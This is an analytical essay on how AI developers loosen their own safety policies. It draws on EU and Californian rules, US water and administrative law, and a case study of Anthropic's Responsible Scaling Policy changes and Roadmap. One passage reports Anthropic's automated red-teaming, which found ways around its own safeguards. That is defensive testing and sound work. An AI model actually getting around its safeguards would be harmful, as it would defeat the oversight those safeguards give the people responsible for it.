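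The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a changelog for every update to a developer's safety framework, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. Developers must also give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can therefore compare the full text of each version, which the public may never see.

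Two less noticed parts of the Code would help to detect erosion. Developers must reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a safeguard that has become less effective. These triggers mostly draw attention to rules that are too lenient, which staff rarely complain about. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. If a developer then loosened the rule for the next tier, the AI Office could check whether the developer had already been expecting a model to reach that tier.

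### Listing every change

Zhu argues that both laws require the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed, but readers first need to know what changed. A changelog can satisfy the EU's "how and why" requirement with a line about less prescriptive safeguards, leaving readers to find the dozen commitments affected. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it loosens or tightens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text.

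An entry for Anthropic's version 2.2 might look like this:

> The ASL-3 Security Standard's footnote on insiders has been loosened. It used to exclude highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now also excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

Zhu's data give some support to the idea that separate items help more than long explanations. Across the eight revisions with a published account, developers who listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified (rank correlation −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation with the account's length in words was only −0.24. Eight revisions are too few to estimate these correlations precisely or to show whether SB 53 has had any effect. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the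 five after it.

A redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, would satisfy Zhu's proposed duty. In Zhu's test on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts left two unclear. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Readers can miss an important deletion among a hundred style corrections, and a redline doesn't label changes as loosening or tightening the policy. Zhu acknowledges that developers could comply in form only, by publishing such a redline and flagging nothing.

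If developers listed and labeled each change to a safety policy, they would presumably label some loosenings as clarifications. The list would still help, because an outsider could compare the old and new wording and dispute a specific label. It would take little extra work, since the people who redraft a policy already know which passages they are editing. But it would only reveal loosenings, not make them harder or show that they were justified.

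### Loosening only for specified reasons

US water law goes much further. Factories and sewage plants need permits that limit the pollution they discharge, and each permit lasts at most five years. Since 1987, the Clean Water Act's anti-backsliding rule has generally barred regulators from weakening a limit when they renew a permit.

The exceptions resemble the honest explanations for loosening a safety commitment. A regulator may relax a limit if:

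- the plant has changed substantially since it got the permit;
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the start;
- in certain cases, the regulator made a technical or legal mistake when it wrote the old limit;
- events outside the plant's control make a weaker limit necessary and there is no reasonable remedy;
- the plant installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still couldn't meet the limit;
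- the plant has qualified for one of several variances elsewhere in the Act.

The exception for new information excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods, so a regulator can't change how it measures pollution and then cite the new measurement as new information. The exception for equipment that falls short loosens the limit only to the level the plant achieved after a real attempt to meet it. Under any exception, the new limit may not be looser than current national standards for the industry or cause the water to violate its quality standard.

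If AI developers followed a similar rule, OpenAI could still have replaced its method of checking safeguards, because it had found a technical mistake in it. Anthropic would have had more trouble removing its 6× buffer. It could have argued that it had tried and failed to measure the buffer, but it would then have had to keep whatever margin it could achieve. None of the exceptions depends on how much a competitor pollutes, so Anthropic would have had to justify version 3.0 under the exception for events outside its control.

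The comparison has limits. National standards cover a plant's competitors too, which makes a strict rule easier to accept. A regulator decides whether an exception applies, while an AI developer would decide for itself unless somebody else had that power. And a plant that knows a strict limit will be hard to undo has a reason to oppose it, or to avoid showing how clean it could be. An AI developer, which writes its own limits, could start with lenient ones.

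### Giving reasons that someone can test

US government agencies may reverse their own rules, but courts can strike down a reversal that the agency has not properly explained. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, expecting about 60% of the cars to have airbags. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in almost all new cars, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The department's safety agency concluded that it could no longer be sure the rule would save many lives, and withdrew it.

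In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that doubts about detachable belts did not explain why the agency had dropped airbags, and that it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court also held that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a reversal, because the agency must explain what the evidence shows and why the uncertainty leads to that decision. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that would phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, unless enough states passed seat-belt laws.

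If Anthropic had been a government agency, a court reviewing version 2.0 could have asked whether the company had considered a less drastic change to its testing schedule, and why uncertainty about the 6× buffer justified removing it.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to reverse a policy. The broadcasting regulator had tightened its policy to treat even a single expletive as a possible violation. The Court ruled that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but needn't prove it better than the old one. The agency must explain the change in more detail if it contradicts earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to address the employees and policymakers who had relied on its promise to pause.

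Courts mostly judge the reasons an agency gives, so a well-written rationalization can pass. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was an exception. The Commerce Secretary had said the census needed a citizenship question to help enforce voting rights. But dated internal records showed that he had wanted the question since taking office and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Court rejected the stated reason as contrived.

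Agencies can spend years defending a rule under this kind of review, so they may avoid writing or correcting rules, which legal scholars call ossification. AI developers could copy the useful parts without the lawsuits by publishing the alternatives they considered for each important loosening, explaining why they rejected them, and keeping dated records for an auditor.

### Fixing the conditions and choosing who decides

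A developer can also decide in advance which results would change a rule. For instance, it might set a biology threshold and plan a trial in which some novices use the model and others don't. It could commit to raise the threshold if the model's users complete no more than 5% more of the laboratory steps than the others, and lower it if they complete at least 20% more. Results in between would change nothing. Everyone could then see that evidence might move the rule in either direction, and the developer couldn't raise its standard of proof after an unwelcome result.

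Setting conditions for change in advance works only for questions the developer can foresee. Nobody in 2023 could have written sensible conditions for every evaluation now in use, and a badly chosen condition would force a change that no one thinks wise. The developer should therefore be able to depart from its conditions, as long as it publishes the departure and the reason.

Someone without a stake in the release could approve the change instead. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust can object but has no veto.

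Under the company's policy, an outside organization that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individual reviewers or their superiors. Close personal relationships with anyone at the company also disqualify them. The policy doesn't set similar conditions for those who approve changes to the policy itself, although a loosened rule can affect every later report.

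Independent approvers have their own bias. If they would share the blame for a disaster but wouldn't be hurt by a delay, they may block good corrections, much as officials tend to keep unnecessary rules. They also know less about the technology and depend on the company for information. They are probably most useful for a few large decisions, such as removing a limit altogether.

When a developer changes a threshold or standard, reporting results under both the old and new criteria is often more informative than adding another layer of approval. As in medicine and accounting, the comparison shows whether the change made a difference, although it doesn't prevent anything. It takes little extra work when the old test is still usable. If the old test was broken, the developer can explain why and still report the result.

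### Anthropic's Roadmap

Anthropic has made one promise that directly concerns loosening commitments for convenience. Its policy commits the company to "strive to avoid" making the dated safety goals in its Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The promise covers only the Roadmap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the rewritten policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and notes that the Roadmap's plans are fully subject to change.

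Anthropic also keeps an archive of goals it has completed or changed, with their old wording, target dates and explanations. This makes the promise much easier to check. As of October 19, 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contained five goals, four that the company considered complete and one that it had retired.

Anthropic's clearest success was meeting its goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards such findings. It had said in advance that it would compare the two sets of findings. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, almost three months before the deadline. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can compare the result with the test it had set.

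A security project went less smoothly. Anthropic had a May 15 deadline for the first phase of a prototype for working under extreme security. Ten days before, it moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to move some systems into isolated environments soon, though it had not concentrated on the physical security controls in the original description. Changing priorities is a legitimate reason for a delay, and the later work suggests that Anthropic wasn't using it as an excuse to abandon the project.

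The retired goal is the hardest test of the pledge. By October 1, Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and to test its own arguments about alignment thoroughly. On October 19, the company reported that it had tested those arguments less extensively than intended. It had stopped running the data check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later run again found nothing. Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

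The result of the data check is evidence about that commitment, which is more than Anthropic offered for most loosenings of its policy. The evidence is limited because the check was meant to catch egregious problems, which are hopefully rare, so it may still be worth keeping even if it has never found one. Anthropic gave no reason for the weaker testing of its alignment arguments, and it had not yet set a replacement goal. Outsiders can't tell whether it retired the goal because it was the wrong one or because part of it had proved too difficult, which the pledge was supposed to rule out.

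A pledge about motives is therefore difficult to enforce, even with a good archive. Anthropic could strengthen it by promising to keep any missed goal on the page, marked as missed, until a replacement is ready. The archive is still better than most changelogs, and it also records additions. On the day Anthropic retired the alignment goal, it added goals for physical security at its data centres, the security of its computing platforms and two policy proposals (Anthropic, 2026).

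### Would this teach companies to promise less?

Critics could do harm by treating every loosened commitment as a betrayal. Suppose one company promises ten strong precautions and later drops two, while another promises three and keeps them all. Critics who counted loosenings would rate the second company higher, though the first still takes more precautions. Other companies would then learn to start with weak promises, and the first company would learn to keep bad rules or quietly ignore them.

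Williams and Freund use a similar argument to partly defend Anthropic's version 3.0. They argue that Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but invoke the exception for competitors, or drop the promise and explain why. Invoking the exception would tempt it to claim that its own model added little risk. They prefer the third choice because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

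Their argument supports openness more than any particular loosening. They warn that people have lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments, that the company will largely evaluate its own work, and that competitors may copy the loosening without adding the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. So a company that withdraws a promise it can't keep can still replace it with one that it can keep.

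Outsiders can reduce the incentive to promise little by judging how strict a framework is, as well as whether it is being tightened or loosened. Stelling and colleagues' scores already measure strictness. Critics can also give credit for a well-supported loosening. If a company publishes a good trial and raises a threshold by the amount the trial justifies, nobody should count that against it.

Larger changes should also face stricter requirements. Companies should list every material edit publicly, report results under both the old and new versions when they change a threshold, and get independent approval before removing a limit altogether. A company could then correct a clumsy testing schedule in a week, but would need much longer to drop a promise to pause. Some companies would still choose vague promises to avoid these requirements, which is a reason for the law to set minimum standards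 for what a framework must contain. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how strict its commitments are.

### Six questions about one loosening

An outsider who wants to judge a particular change can ask:

1. *Does the developer cite new evidence?* It should concern the risk that this rule addresses.
2. *Did the developer have that evidence before the rule began to restrict it?* A reason recorded while the rule cost nothing is unlikely to be an excuse for avoiding the cost.
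3. *Who decided?* People with a stake in the release may judge the evidence leniently.
4. *Did the developer disclose the change and its direction?* If not, nobody outside can assess the reasons.
5. *Would equally strong evidence in the other direction have tightened the rule?* Past cases are the best guide.
6. *Did anything replace the lost protection?* A replacement should affect the same decisions or reduce the same risk.

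Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the change was small, the company explained it, and the timing looked bad. Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers eight days before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4.

In this case, Anthropic did best on disclosure. It stated the change and its direction in the changelog and published a redline, although its update page called the revision minor. But readers can't tell how large the exclusion was, because Anthropic didn't say how many people have the access that defines it. Readers have since disagreed about who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" can't include employees of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose data centres run the models. If it did, the change would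 have removed far more protection.

Anthropic cited no new evidence, only an argument about how attacks were likely to happen. The company may have thought of the argument long before the rule mattered, but no public record shows when. It did know that the rule might soon apply. Anthropic says that when it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it acknowledged that coming models might need the stronger protections. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began putting them in place before any model required them. Its staff were therefore working on the standard while the old footnote was still in force. This is consistent with Anthropic changing the footnote for an honest reason or for a convenient one.

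Anthropic had another option if it couldn't meet the old standard in time. Version 2.2, like the version before it, let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Trust. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether it considered this, or whether its security on May 13 would have met the old standard. The second question is the most important one about the change, and Anthropic could have answered it by reporting under both versions.

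There is almost as little public information about who made the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included proposing policy updates to the board, but it isn't public who first suggested this one, whether that person was also responsible for meeting the release date, or whether anyone objected.

Outsiders also can't know what Anthropic would have done if a review that May had found insiders more dangerous than expected. Tightening the footnote might have delayed the release, and Anthropic is not known to have ever tightened a standard just before having to meet it. But the company applied the whole ASL-3 standard that month because it couldn't resolve a doubt, so unwelcome evidence did affect its decisions.

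Anthropic offered little to replace the protection. In the new footnote, it promised robust controls against employees without access to the relevant systems, and further improvements as it prepared for higher security levels. In Version 3.0, it later dropped its commitment to reach those levels unilaterally. The closest substitute is the company's plan to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, which the Roadmap schedules for January 1, 2027, almost twenty months after the exclusion took effect.

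These answers show that Anthropic loosened the rule without citing new evidence, at a time when it stood to benefit, but they don't establish why. Three facts would help a great deal: when someone first proposed the change, roughly what share of employees it excluded, and whether the company's security already met the old standard. Anthropic could give all three to an independent reviewer, and probably publish most of them, without making theft easier.
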